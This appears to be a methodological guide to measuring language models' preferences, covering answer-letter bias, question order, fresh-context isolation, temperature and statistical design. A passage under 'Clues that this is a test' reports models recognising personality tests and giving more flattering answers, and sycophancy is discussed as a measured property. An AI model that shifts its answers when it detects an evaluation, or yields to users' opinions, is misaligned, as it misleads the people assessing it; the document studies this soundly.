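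Most of these models give a fixed letter when choosing between two identical portfolios, where no preference is possible, so a fixed letter is how they answer a tie. If such a model were indifferent throughout, it would lock on nearly every item, far above the floor of 34 per cent. A lock count above the floor therefore shows that the letter or position determines the answers, but not that the model has an underlying preference. Won and colleagues treat a locked answer as an invalid reading of the model's values. This is right if a tester wants to read 50 per cent as a considered balance, but some of the locked dilemmas may still be ties.

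Adding a few identical pairs to a test will show how the model handles ties, provided they use the same prompt as the real items. Buchanan and Foster found that rewording the prompt could change the result greatly. Ministral 3 8B went from 0.09 to 0.72 with a more compact prompt, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.80 to 0.17 with a prompt that used slightly different verbs and nouns.

### Indifference or an overridden preference

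Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that order-dependent answers are a way of expressing indifference. When the models had no clear favourite in a pair, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B, whichever option the letter stood for. On this account, models have learned to give a fixed letter when they have no preference and the format doesn't let them say so.

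Part of the evidence comes from fitting utilities, numbers that rank all the outcomes in a large set of comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities better predicted choices left out of the fitting when they averaged both orders, which counts a pair as a tie if the model gives the same letter in both. They also describe a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o took the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000 and the money in both when it was $10,000, but at $3,000 it answered A in both.

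The example with the car shows that GPT-4o wasn't ignoring the options. The better fit is weaker evidence, because averaging cancels a bias towards a letter whatever causes it. If the model slightly preferred the car but its bias towards a letter overrode this preference, the average would also be 50 per cent, and counting the pair as a tie would still be more accurate than counting it as a firm preference. These experiments also don't examine training, so they can't show that models learned to use a fixed letter to express anything.

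Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, argue that order can override a preference the model does have. They compare answers at temperatures of 0 and 1. Both orders occur equally often, and each pair of options falls into one of three classes:

| Class | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1, over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference | Same option in both orders | That option wins more than half |
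| Fragile preference | Pick depends on the order | One option wins more than half |
| Indifference | Pick depends on the order | Each option wins half |

In their example, option $a$ has a utility of 5, option $b$ has a utility of 5.1, and whichever comes first gets an extra 0.2. At temperature 0 the first option always wins, since $5 + 0.2$ exceeds 5.1 and $5.1 + 0.2$ exceeds 5. To imitate temperature 1, they also add a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option. When $a$ comes first, it wins if this amount is above −0.1, which happens 62.5 per cent of the time. When $b$ comes first, it wins if the amount is above −0.3, which happens 87.5 per cent of the time. Averaged over both orders, $b$ wins 62.5 per cent of the time, which reveals the preference hidden at temperature 0.

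Yin and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, small models now several generations old. The models had to choose the better wall colour for a child's room and the stronger of two job candidates. Each model compared one pair of colours at each of four quality levels, for twelve pairs in total. At temperature 0, the models picked the same position at least 98 per cent of the time for every colour pair. At temperature 1, with 600 comparisons per pair, they showed a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve colour pairs and five of twelve résumé pairs. After a correction for making twelve tests at once, five colour pairs and four résumé pairs remained significant.

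Most of these preferences were slight, with the winning colour typically getting 54 to 56 per cent of the choices, though Llama 3 8B chose hot pink over burgundy 65 per cent of the time. The researchers had also selected pairs in which neither option consistently won, so the results don't show how common overridden preferences are. Which pairs count as indifferent also depends on the sample size, since with enough draws almost any pair will differ detectably from 50 per cent. A tester who uses these classes should decide beforehand how large a preference has to be to matter.

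A preference of 54 per cent in these experiments would look like indifference in the data of Mazeika and colleagues, so the two accounts are compatible for very small preferences. They differ on whether an order-dependent answer can go against the model's preference. If the options are tied, it can't, but if the model has a preference, it will sometimes pick the option it likes less.

Another result is hard to reconcile with a fixed answer meaning "no preference". In the experiments with colours, GPT-4o-mini chose the first of two ideal colours 98 per cent of the time, but the second of two harsh ones 79 per cent of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, the only larger model tested, showed the same reversal, choosing the first ideal colour 91 per cent of the time and the second harsh one 98 per cent of the time. The models answered with the name of the colour, so the effect came from position alone.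 A model could still have one convention for ties between good options and another for ties between bad ones, but that hypothesis is more complicated than a single fixed answer.

DeepSeek's lock on one answer letter weakens when it can reason, but this doesn't settle the dispute either. Reasoning may reveal a preference that the lock had hidden, or it may create one where the model had none.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

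The easiest way to detect indifference is to ask the model. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added the answers "Equal" and "Depends" to moral dilemmas and reported how often models chose them. Offering both helps distinguish a judgment that two actions are equally good from a need for more information. But a model's choices may not match its stated indifference.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, showed this with models that played the part of a user. The prompt said that the user had no colour preference, and the models reported this correctly when asked. Yet when the researchers changed the user's appetite for risk, the choice between a bright and a muted phone case could change too. Such unrelated choices shifted noticeably in 38 to 76 per cent of 477 invented situations, depending on the model. When the prompt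 stated a definite preference instead, this happened in at most 3.6 per cent. Ren and colleagues require only that irrelevant changes don't affect an indifferent user's choices, not that the user chooses each colour half the time. Their models were following a description of somebody else, so the result may not apply to a model's own preferences.

A better test would improve one option in small steps, because the three explanations of a lock predict different results. Suppose GPT-4o gives the same letter in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. The tester first confirms that it chooses $3,200 over $3,000 in both orders, and then offers the car against $3,200. If the car and $3,000 were tied, the extra $200 should make the model choose the money in both orders. If the lock continues at $3,200, $3,400 and $3,600, at most one of these amounts can be exactly tied with the car.

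| Explanation | Small improvement to X | Large improvement to X | Letter pull when one option is clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie, marked by a fixed letter | X wins in both orders | X wins in both orders | Absent |
| A weak preference, overridden | The lock may continue, but X becomes more probable | X wins in both orders | Still present in the probabilities |
| Options not read | No change | No change | The model never follows the better option |

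The test works best with token probabilities, or with many draws at a temperature of 1, because these can reveal a change before the most probable letter changes. A car and a sum of money may be hard to compare, so a model might have no preference between them across a whole range of sums. It would then keep giving the same letter after a small improvement to one option, even though the letter wasn't overriding a preference. The last column therefore matters as much as the first, because if a fixed letter only marks a tie, the bias towards it should disappear when the model has a clear favourite.

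*Incoherent Values?* (Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) provides most of the material needed to tell indifference from a fixed answer letter, though it was built for another purpose. The study used 100 sets of seven statements, each running from a less to a more desirable version of the same outcome, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this condition in 41 per cent of the sequences without reasoning and 59 per cent with it. The criterion is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure, but it also accepts a sequence that stays at 50 per cent for several steps. A tester would look for a fixed answer letter in those flat stretches by separating the results for the two orders and checking how much the outcome must improve before the rate moves from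 50 per cent.

In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test, position decided none of seven open models' 1,260 comparisons when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It decided 14 per cent of comparisons when a higher return came with a higher risk, and 42 per cent when a fitted formula rated the two portfolios as equal. Both main readings predict this rise, because a constant pull towards one position also matters more when the options are close.

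The probabilities better distinguish indifference from a fixed answer letter. In Llama 3.1 70B, the pull towards the first option averaged 0.56 on the log-odds scale and differed by only 0.07 between easier and harder choices, so it doesn't look like a sign of indifference. In Gemma 2 9B, the pull averaged 0.79 but differed by 0.90, so it was far from constant. The reason a model keeps giving the same letter may therefore differ between models, and a tester would have to run the experiment on each one.

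## Asking each question in a fresh conversation

The two-order check for letter lock is unreliable if the model's first answer is still in the context when it gives the second. The model may then repeat its earlier choice of option, which would make a bias towards one letter look like a firm preference. Asking every question in a fresh context prevents this, but takes more calls than asking several questions together.

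Kreutner and colleagues distinguish three ways of presenting a set of questions. In *single-item* presentation, each question gets its own conversation. In *sequential* presentation, the questions follow one another in one conversation, so the model sees its earlier answers. In a *battery*, one prompt contains all the questions and the model answers them in one reply. A question in a sequence can affect only the answers that come after it, but the last question in a battery can also affect the first answer, because the model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything.

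### How one question affects another

The model's own earlier answers are the easiest influence to measure. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open models pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and measured the probability of "yes" for the second question. The two conversations differed in a single token, so any difference in that probability came from the first answer. Switching the first answer changed the probability by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

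In Llama 3.1 70B, a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely in only 36 per cent of question pairs. Some of this could be consistency, since a respondent who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the direction of the effect also depended on the system message, which doesn't change how the questions are logically related. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was more likely to repeat its first answer in 12 per cent of pairs when the message cast it as a survey respondent, and in 81 per cent when the message cast it as a helpful assistant. A tester therefore can't correct for earlier answers by subtracting a fixed amount.

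A model's judgment of one item can also depend on the other items in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had open models judge 2,000 items per task, first one at a time and then in random groups of 25. Qwen3-4B graded one student's answer as correct when it saw the answer alone, as partly correct in two groups, and as correct in a third. It gave each verdict a probability of at least 0.85.

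In five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, moving an item to a new random group changed 11 to 22 per cent of decisions about harmful comments and student answers. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items' identifiers changed at most 8.4 per cent. In four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, a new group changed 6 to 15 per cent of decisions. Ambiguous items were affected most, as they are by the order of options. When the five smaller models decided whether a review deserved four stars or more, which is usually obvious, a new group changed only 3 to 4 per cent of decisions.

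Xie and Alanwar also stopped the models partway through a reply and edited what they had read or written. Swapping in verdicts from another group changed 7 to 23 per cent of decisions, and swapping in other texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9 to 26 per cent. Contrast may be part of the reason, since a mild insult can look less serious among threats than among compliments, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

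Shuffling the items doesn't stop a model's verdict on one item from depending on the others in its group. Taking the majority verdict over nine different orders of the same group still left 52 to 60 per cent of the changes between groups. Taking the majority over fifteen different random groups gives the model's typical answer to an item shown with others, but that answer still differed from its answer to the item alone on 8 to 18 per cent of items.

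Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these changes because the corrections and new errors largely cancel out. In the five smaller models, agreement with human labels moved by at most 0.033 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the four larger models, agreement on harmful comments rose by 0.011 to 0.057, although a new group still changed 8 to 15 per cent of those decisions. A preference test has no correct labels, so a tester is even less likely to notice the changes.

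Asking questions together can also affect ratings of a single text. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), models scored a business venture on ten criteria, and many scores differed significantly depending on whether they were given together or one at a time. Sensitivity to question order varies between models, at least among older ones. In *CAPE* (2025), the personality profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable when the order changed, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped.

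### Clues that this is a test

Twenty questions about worrying, parties and tidiness look more like a personality test than a single question about worrying does. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how many questions from a 100-item personality questionnaire each prompt contained, and started a fresh context for each prompt. As the number rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's average conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale, and its average neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, its scores moved in the flattering direction by 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. In a comparison of 1 and 10 questions per prompt, all eight models shifted the same way, by 0.18 to 1.06 standard deviations.

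Salecha and colleagues attribute this to models detecting that they are being assessed. Given five random questions from a personality survey, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the survey as a personality test more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test shifted its answers to single questions about as much as asking five questions at once did. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because a single-question prompt contains no earlier answers that could cause the shift. When the team reversed the wording of every item, the shift roughly halved, so a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale may account for part of it.

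A long conversation can also give a model clues that it is being tested. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), AI characters answered a series of prompts in one continuous conversation. One character described the session as a "lightning round" and asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". The characters became more aware of the test as the session went on. This is only an illustration, since each character answered each prompt once and the most vocal character's instructions made it wary of exploitation.

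Researchers have tested parts of this account on newer models, but their work leaves open whether these models' answers still become more flattering as more questions share a prompt. Okada and colleagues told their models to make a good impression and didn't vary the number of questions per prompt. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) asked GPT-4.1 mini and two Llama 3.1 models one survey question at a time, with each model answering as an invented American. The models still chose socially approved answers more often than real respondents did. However, on every question with a clearly approved answer, that answer was also the more left-wing one, so a political lean could produce the same result.

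Models no longer need several questions to recognize which trait is being tested. Those tested by Han and colleagues could nearly always name the trait from a single item. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) instead asked seven open models whether a given item measured a given trait or value. On a score where 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.69 to 0.83 on four published questionnaires, but only 0.09 on everyday requests paired with possible replies. The low score may be partly because the researchers assigned traits to the replies using correlations with people's questionnaire scores, and such links may not be obvious to any reader.

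Rewriting the items made their purpose harder to recognise. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On one personality questionnaire, the intended trait explained 49 per cent of the variation in a model's answers before the rewriting and 24 per cent after it, on average over eight models. The drop on a values questionnaire was smaller and less certain. A model's personality may therefore appear consistent partly because the model recognises which items belong together, which it can do even when every item has its own conversation.

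Asking each question in a fresh conversation keeps clues from accumulating, but it doesn't stop a model from recognizing a famous questionnaire. It also doesn't remove a bias towards one end of the scale, which Meyer and colleagues found even though they asked every item separately.

### Imitating people and measuring the model

The largest comparison of the three presentations favours asking everything at once. Kreutner and colleagues gave ten open models the profiles of 7,530 participants in an American election survey and had each model answer as each person. The sixteen questions asked how warmly the person felt towards different social groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model did three runs per profile and presentation, for a total of 10.8 million answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the reference model. Group distance is the average distance a demographic group's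 simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of its real answers.

| Presentation | Group distance | Error per person | Calls per profile | Input tokens per profile | Time for the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item | 14.73 | 17.87 | 16 | 4,288 | 3 h 22 min |
| Sequential | 14.18 | 18.23 | 16 | 8,216 | 9 h 29 min |
| Battery | 13.56 | 17.67 | 1 | 723 | 1 h 35 min |

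The battery matched the groups about 8 per cent better than single questions did, using a sixth of the input and less than half the computing time, but predictions for individuals hardly improved. The sequence was the slowest because every new call included the whole conversation so far. Results varied more among smaller models. Compared with single questions, the battery reduced Llama 3.2 1B's group distance from 27.5 to 18.2 but raised Gemma 3 4B's from 16.4 to 17.6. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the battery as the default for questionnaires with long personal profiles, after checking it on the model and task being used.

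Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, and reached a similar conclusion. Their method puts related survey questions in one prompt, with the easier ones first, so that earlier answers can inform later ones. For example, correctly predicting how important religion is to someone helps the model predict that person's view of same-sex marriage. The method cut token use by more than half and generally predicted people's answers better than separate prompts did.

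This advantage becomes a fault when the aim is to measure the model. A simulated respondent's answers should be consistent with each other in the way a real person's are, and they can be checked against real answers. A tester who wants to know how a model weighs confidentiality against care has no such answers, so a closer match to American voters wouldn't show that the result was more accurate. If the model's choice on the third dilemma depends on what it said about the first two, the third result partly repeats the first two.

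Survey respondents also answer questions one after another, so their answers contain carry-over from earlier questions. Asking a model all the questions in one conversation may match their answers better partly because it reproduces some of this carry-over. That would be useful for simulating respondents, but misleading if the aim is to measure the model itself.

Cost is a weaker argument for batteries than the table suggests, because many services can store the processed form of instructions that open every prompt and reuse it (prefix caching). Xie and Alanwar recommend asking ambiguous items one per prompt and using caching to recover most of the extra cost. The questions stay isolated because the cached part contains only text that they all share. Forced-choice items about values also rarely need a long personal profile, so there is less text to repeat.

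### Question order and near-certain answers

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Among those asked about Clinton first, 50 per cent said Clinton was and 60 per cent said Gore was. Among those asked about Gore first, 57 per cent said Clinton was and 68 per cent said Gore was. Gore led Clinton by 18 points when comparing the answers about whichever man came first, and by 3 points when comparing the answers about whichever came second.

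One quantity barely moved. The share of people who gave different answers about the two men was 22.1 per cent in one order and 22.5 per cent in the other. Psychologists call this regularity the QQ equality, short for "quantum question", because it follows from a model that borrows its mathematics from quantum measurement. If $M_{AB}$ is the probability that the two answers differ when question A comes first, the equality states that

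$$M_{AB} = M_{BA}$$

The QQ equality holds closely across 72 sets of human data. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) tested whether it also holds for the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

Kang's procedure commits each possible answer to the conversation:

1. Ask question A and read the probabilities of both answers.
2. Make two copies of the conversation, and write one answer into each as the model's own.
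3. Ask question B in each copy and read the probabilities again.
4. Weight each copy by the probability of its first answer.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with B first.

This gives the probability of every combination of answers, including those that sampling would rarely produce. Asking A and B in separate conversations and multiplying their probabilities wouldn't work, because that assumes the first answer doesn't affect the second.

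The equality failed for 13 of 18 pairs of questions and held for five, but neither result means much because the model's answers were *saturated* in 17 of the pairs. Kang defines this as more than half of the measured probabilities exceeding 0.99 for one answer. A poll result of 60 per cent comes from people who disagree, whereas a model with a probability of 0.999 resembles one person with a fixed answer, so changing the order of the questions tends either to reverse the answer completely or to have no effect. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent didn't help much, since seven of the eight pairs tested that way remained saturated.

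The letters also had a large effect. In one pair, $M_{AB} - M_{BA}$ was −0.56 with one assignment of A and B to the answers and +0.92 when the letters were swapped. The equality can hold even when the order of the questions matters. In another pair, changing the order moved the share of "yes" by 39 points for each question, but the equality held because the two answers always agreed.

Even with well-spread probabilities, the equality couldn't show how a model arrives at its answers. Kang proves that a simple process of repetition satisfies it too. Suppose a respondent says yes to A with probability $a$ and to B with probability $b$ when each comes first. On the second question, the respondent repeats the first answer with probability $r$ and otherwise answers as if the question had come first. Then

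$$M_{AB} = (1-r)\,[a(1-b) + (1-a)b]$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so $M_{BA}$ is the same. But asking A first still changes the share of "yes" answers to B by $r(a-b)$.

With the Gallup figures and $r = 0.4$, this process gives 61 per cent for Gore and 57 per cent for Clinton when each is asked about second, close to the real results. But it also predicts that 30 per cent of people would give different answers about the two men, well above the actual 22 per cent, so repetition explains the voters' answers poorly. The proof matters because an audit that checked only the equality couldn't rule out repetition.

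Kang tested one small model, so the share of saturated pairs may not carry over to others, but larger commercial models also give near-certain answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 82.7 per cent of combinations of item and model produced the same answer in all 33 draws. With a model like that, a hundred runs of one sequence of questions could all give the same answer, even if a different sequence would reverse it. Anyone who reads token probabilities as the opinions of a population should first check how many of them are close to 0 or 1.

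### A checklist for isolation

Opening a new chat window doesn't guarantee a fresh context. The following steps make isolation more likely and let others check it:

- Switch off saved memory, personalisation and custom instructions, or use an interface that has none. As a test, mention an invented word in one conversation and ask for it in the next. If the model produces the word, something carried over.
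- Save the complete request for every call. A script that adds each reply to a running list of messages turns single-item presentation into a sequence without any warning.
- Record the system message, including any text that the client program adds, since the access route alone can change a model's choices.
- Request a fixed, dated version of the model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer one. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists version updates as a source of instability. GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores survived one such update, but only a repeat of the test can establish that.
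- Shuffle the calls so that items, option orders and repetitions are mixed over the whole run. If all the calls with one option order ran on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, a change in the service overnight would look like an effect of order.
- When running an open model, check whether processing several prompts in parallel changes the answers. Kang found that parallel processing distorted generated text with one version of the software, and repeated the affected checks one prompt at a time.

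### When to study a sequence

People also use models in longer conversations, and some properties, such as sycophancy (the tendency to give way to a user's opinion), appear only over several turns. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* puts a first answer into the conversation and measures whether the model abandons it after a follow-up message. Asking the follow-up in a fresh conversation would remove the effect, because the model would have no earlier answer to abandon.

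Measuring gradual drift also requires a continuous conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire. Their scores typically varied by only 2 to 4 per cent between separate conversations, but four of the five models' scores rose within a conversation that included nine neutral exchanges. Repeating the questionnaire only in fresh conversations would have missed this rise.

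A model's answers about itself may not show drift that observers can detect. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play people with personality traits of varying strength. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, the models' descriptions of themselves hardly changed, but observers' ratings of the characters with the strongest traits fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format.

A tester who studies a sequence of questions should still ask each one alone as a baseline, because otherwise they can't tell how much the conversation changed the answer. They should also vary the order of the questions between conversations, unless they are testing a particular order. Twenty answers from one conversation aren't independent observations, so the tester needs many conversations as well as many questions.

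## Deciding how often to ask and analysing the answers

Forty draws of the library item, half in each order, might give 24 picks for the broad course, or 60 per cent. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a result and the model's true rate $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $n = 40$ and a true rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is about 0.08, the figure that Won and colleagues give for their test. The 95 per cent margin is therefore about 16 percentage points either way, so 24 out of 40 is compatible with no preference. The margin falls to 10 points with 100 draws and to 5 with 400. Forty identical answers don't prove that a model always chooses the same option, since a model that chooses it 93 per cent of the time would produce 40 identical answers about one time in 18.

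Sampling more answers to the same question gives a better estimate of how often one model picks each option for that item in that wording. It can't show whether the model also prefers breadth in the item about home help for pensioners, or whether it would answer differently if the question said "fund" instead of "start".

Single answers can be unstable even when averages over many items are stable. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice, with identical prompts. The two answers matched in 70.5 per cent of the 139 cases where both were valid. Another 35 items appeared in more than one questionnaire, and the models' average answers to them correlated at 0.92 between the two appearances.

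### Temperature

Sampling at temperature zero doesn't show how strongly a model leans towards an answer, and it doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in which the computing infrastructure alone made accuracy at temperature zero vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

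At temperature 1, the share of times a model picks an option estimates the probability it assigns to that option. Lower temperatures exaggerate its preferences and higher ones flatten them, so a tester can't compare the strength of two models' preferences if one ran at 0.5 and the other at 1.

Many services no longer let users set the temperature. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets it to anything but the default. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, indicates that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 does with reasoning off. When the temperature can't be set, the tester should leave it out of the request, draw repeatedly, and report "provider's default" instead of assuming a temperature of 1. The results describe the model as its provider serves it,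 and its consistency can't be meaningfully compared with that of another model run at temperature zero.

### Eighteen items, forty draws each

Suppose a tester writes 18 items that all set breadth against depth and draws 40 answers to each, for a total of 720. A program that treats these answers as independent will report a margin of error of 3.7 points around an average of 50 per cent. But answers to the same item resemble each other, so the 720 answers contain much less information about new items than this margin implies.

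Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the model's true rates between items, and $\mu_w$ the average variance of a single draw within an item. With $N$ items and $R$ draws of each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

Extra draws shrink only the second term. The within-item correlation is $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\mu_w)$, and the *design effect*, the factor by which treating all answers as independent understates the variance, is

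$$1 + (R-1)\rho$$

With $R = 40$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is $1 + 39 \times 0.5 = 20.5$. The effective sample size is $720/20.5$, or about 35, so the margin of error for a conclusion about new items is 16.5 points. The table compares other designs at the same correlation.

| Items | Draws per item | Answers | Effective sample | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 23.1 points |
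| 18 | 10 | 180 | 33 | 17.1 points |
| 18 | 40 | 720 | 35 | 16.5 points |
| 18 | 1,000 | 18,000 | 36 | 16.3 points |
| 72 | 10 | 720 | 131 | 8.6 points |
| 360 | 2 | 720 | 480 | 4.5 points |

If the tester cares only about these 18 items, the variation between them isn't an error and the margin is just 2.6 points, so the usual 3.7 is wrong for both purposes. In a test of 16 models on 99 programming problems, Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals were typically about half as wide as they should be for new problems and twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set. NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes generalized accuracy, which covers new problems, from benchmark accuracy, which covers the fixed set. A preference test needs the same distinction. Even the wider margin assumes that the items resemble a random sample of possible items, but testers don't choose dilemmas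 at random.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an example. For the programming problems, the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 at a temperature of 0.3. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), on models that give way to pressure, found 0.46 on the log-odds scale, which is a slightly different quantity. In *AMEL* (2026), on how earlier messages bias models' judgments, differences between items accounted for only 6.6 per cent of the variance in the bias score.

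Firm preferences raise the correlation. If a model's rates average 50 per cent over the items, $\rho$ is at least the square of the concentration index that Won and colleagues use. A model with GPT-5.5's index of 0.95 would then have a correlation of at least 0.90, and its 720 answers would carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

### Spending the budget

New items therefore usually add more information than new draws, but they cost more, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of draws per item that gives the most precision for the money:

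$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{draw}}}}$$

If a new item costs as much as 100 draws, the best number of draws per item is 10 at $\rho = 0.5$ and about three at $\rho = 0.9$. The recommended pilot uses two or three runs per item to estimate the correlation. For a forced-choice test, two or three draws in each order would be a sensible equivalent.

Comparing two models takes a related calculation. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller gives a formula for the number of items, $n$, needed to detect a difference of $\delta$ when both models answer the same items. At the usual 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, it becomes

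$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across items of the true difference between the models, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of a single draw from each model, and $K$ is the number of draws per item. Suppose $\omega^2 = 0.09$, $\sigma_A^2 = \sigma_B^2 = 0.125$, and the tester wants to detect a 10-point difference. With 40 draws per item, the tester needs 76 items, or 3,040 calls per model. With two draws per item, the tester needs 169 items but 338 calls per model.

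Some of the calls also need to go to different wordings, because an error caused by a wording that all items share doesn't average out over items. If one wording typically shifts a model's picks by 5 points, a thousand items in that wording still carry the 5-point error, while averaging over four wordings halves it. Messing's variance formula accounts for this with separate terms for items, wordings, their interactions and repeated calls. On MMLU, items accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance of the average score and wordings for under 3 per cent. Asking each question three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that added items first and wordings afterwards. Preference items may depend more on wording than exam questions do, so they need their own pilot to decide how to divide calls between items and wordings.

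### One model for all the answers

A mixed-effects logistic model can use every answer without treating all of them as independent. Let X be the option that represents the same property in every item, such as breadth. Let $F$ be $+1$ when X comes first and $-1$ when it comes second, and let $A$ be $+1$ when X has the letter A and $-1$ when it has B. For item $i$ in wording $j$,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{X})}{1-P(\text{X})} = d + uF + vA + a_i + f_iF + w_j$$

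As before, $d$, $u$ and $v$ are the effects of content, position and label. The term $a_i$ is the amount by which the pull of item $i$'s content differs from the average, $f_i$ does the same for its position effect, and $w_j$ belongs to the wording. The program treats these last three as random draws from normal distributions and estimates their spread, so the uncertainty of $d$ reflects the number of items. In the notation of the statistics language R, the model is

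```
pick_x ~ first + label_a + (1 + first | item) + (1 | wording)
```

With only the usual two orders, $F$ and $A$ are always equal, so the tester keeps only one of them, and its coefficient estimates $u + v$. If each item has its own paraphrases, the wording term has to be specific to the item.

Researchers already fit models of this kind. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) let the base rate and the effect of the instruction vary by question, and dropped a term for the repetition number because its variance was close to zero. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), which used questions about images, included fixed terms for the set of labels and the punctuation around the options. *Talked Out of the Truth* first tested whether the effect of pressure depended on how the conversation was set up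 and, because it did, reported each set-up separately instead of averaging them.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend the same family of models, partly because it also estimates how difficult each item is. But the fit can become unstable when a model gives the same answer on nearly every draw, since the log odds of 40 out of 40 are infinite. A simpler and safer analysis in that case is to average the two orders within each item and treat the 18 resulting rates as the data. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{18}$. With so few items, the multiplier for a 95 per cent margin is 2.11 instead of 1.96. *GYROval* also recommends analysing the data by item, and calls pooling repeated answers "pseudoreplication".

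Neither analysis helps if X means something different in each item. Each of Won and colleagues' 18 dilemmas sets a different pair of values against each other, so an average of $d$ across them would be meaningless.

### From pairs to a scale

Some tests compare many options with each other and aim to place them all on one scale. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score $\beta$ and assumes that

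$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

so the log odds are just the difference between the scores. Adding $\gamma$ to the log odds when $i$ comes first, and subtracting it when $i$ comes second, accounts for order.

Suppose the library could spend its gift on a reading course, home visits or longer opening hours, and a model compares each pair 20 times in each order. For each pair, the content gap is the average of the log odds from the two orders, and the order term is half their difference.

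| Pair | Picks of the first-named option when shown first | When shown second | Content gap | Order term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course, visits | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.968 | 0.767 |
| Visits, hours | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.347 | 0.752 |
| Course, hours | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 1.408 | 0.789 |

Only differences between scores matter, so their sum can be set to zero. Each score is then the sum of that option's gaps, divided by three:

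$$\beta_{\text{course}} = \frac{0.968+1.408}{3} = 0.792, \quad \beta_{\text{visits}} = \frac{-0.968+0.347}{3} = -0.207, \quad \beta_{\text{hours}} = \frac{-0.347-1.408}{3} = -0.585$$

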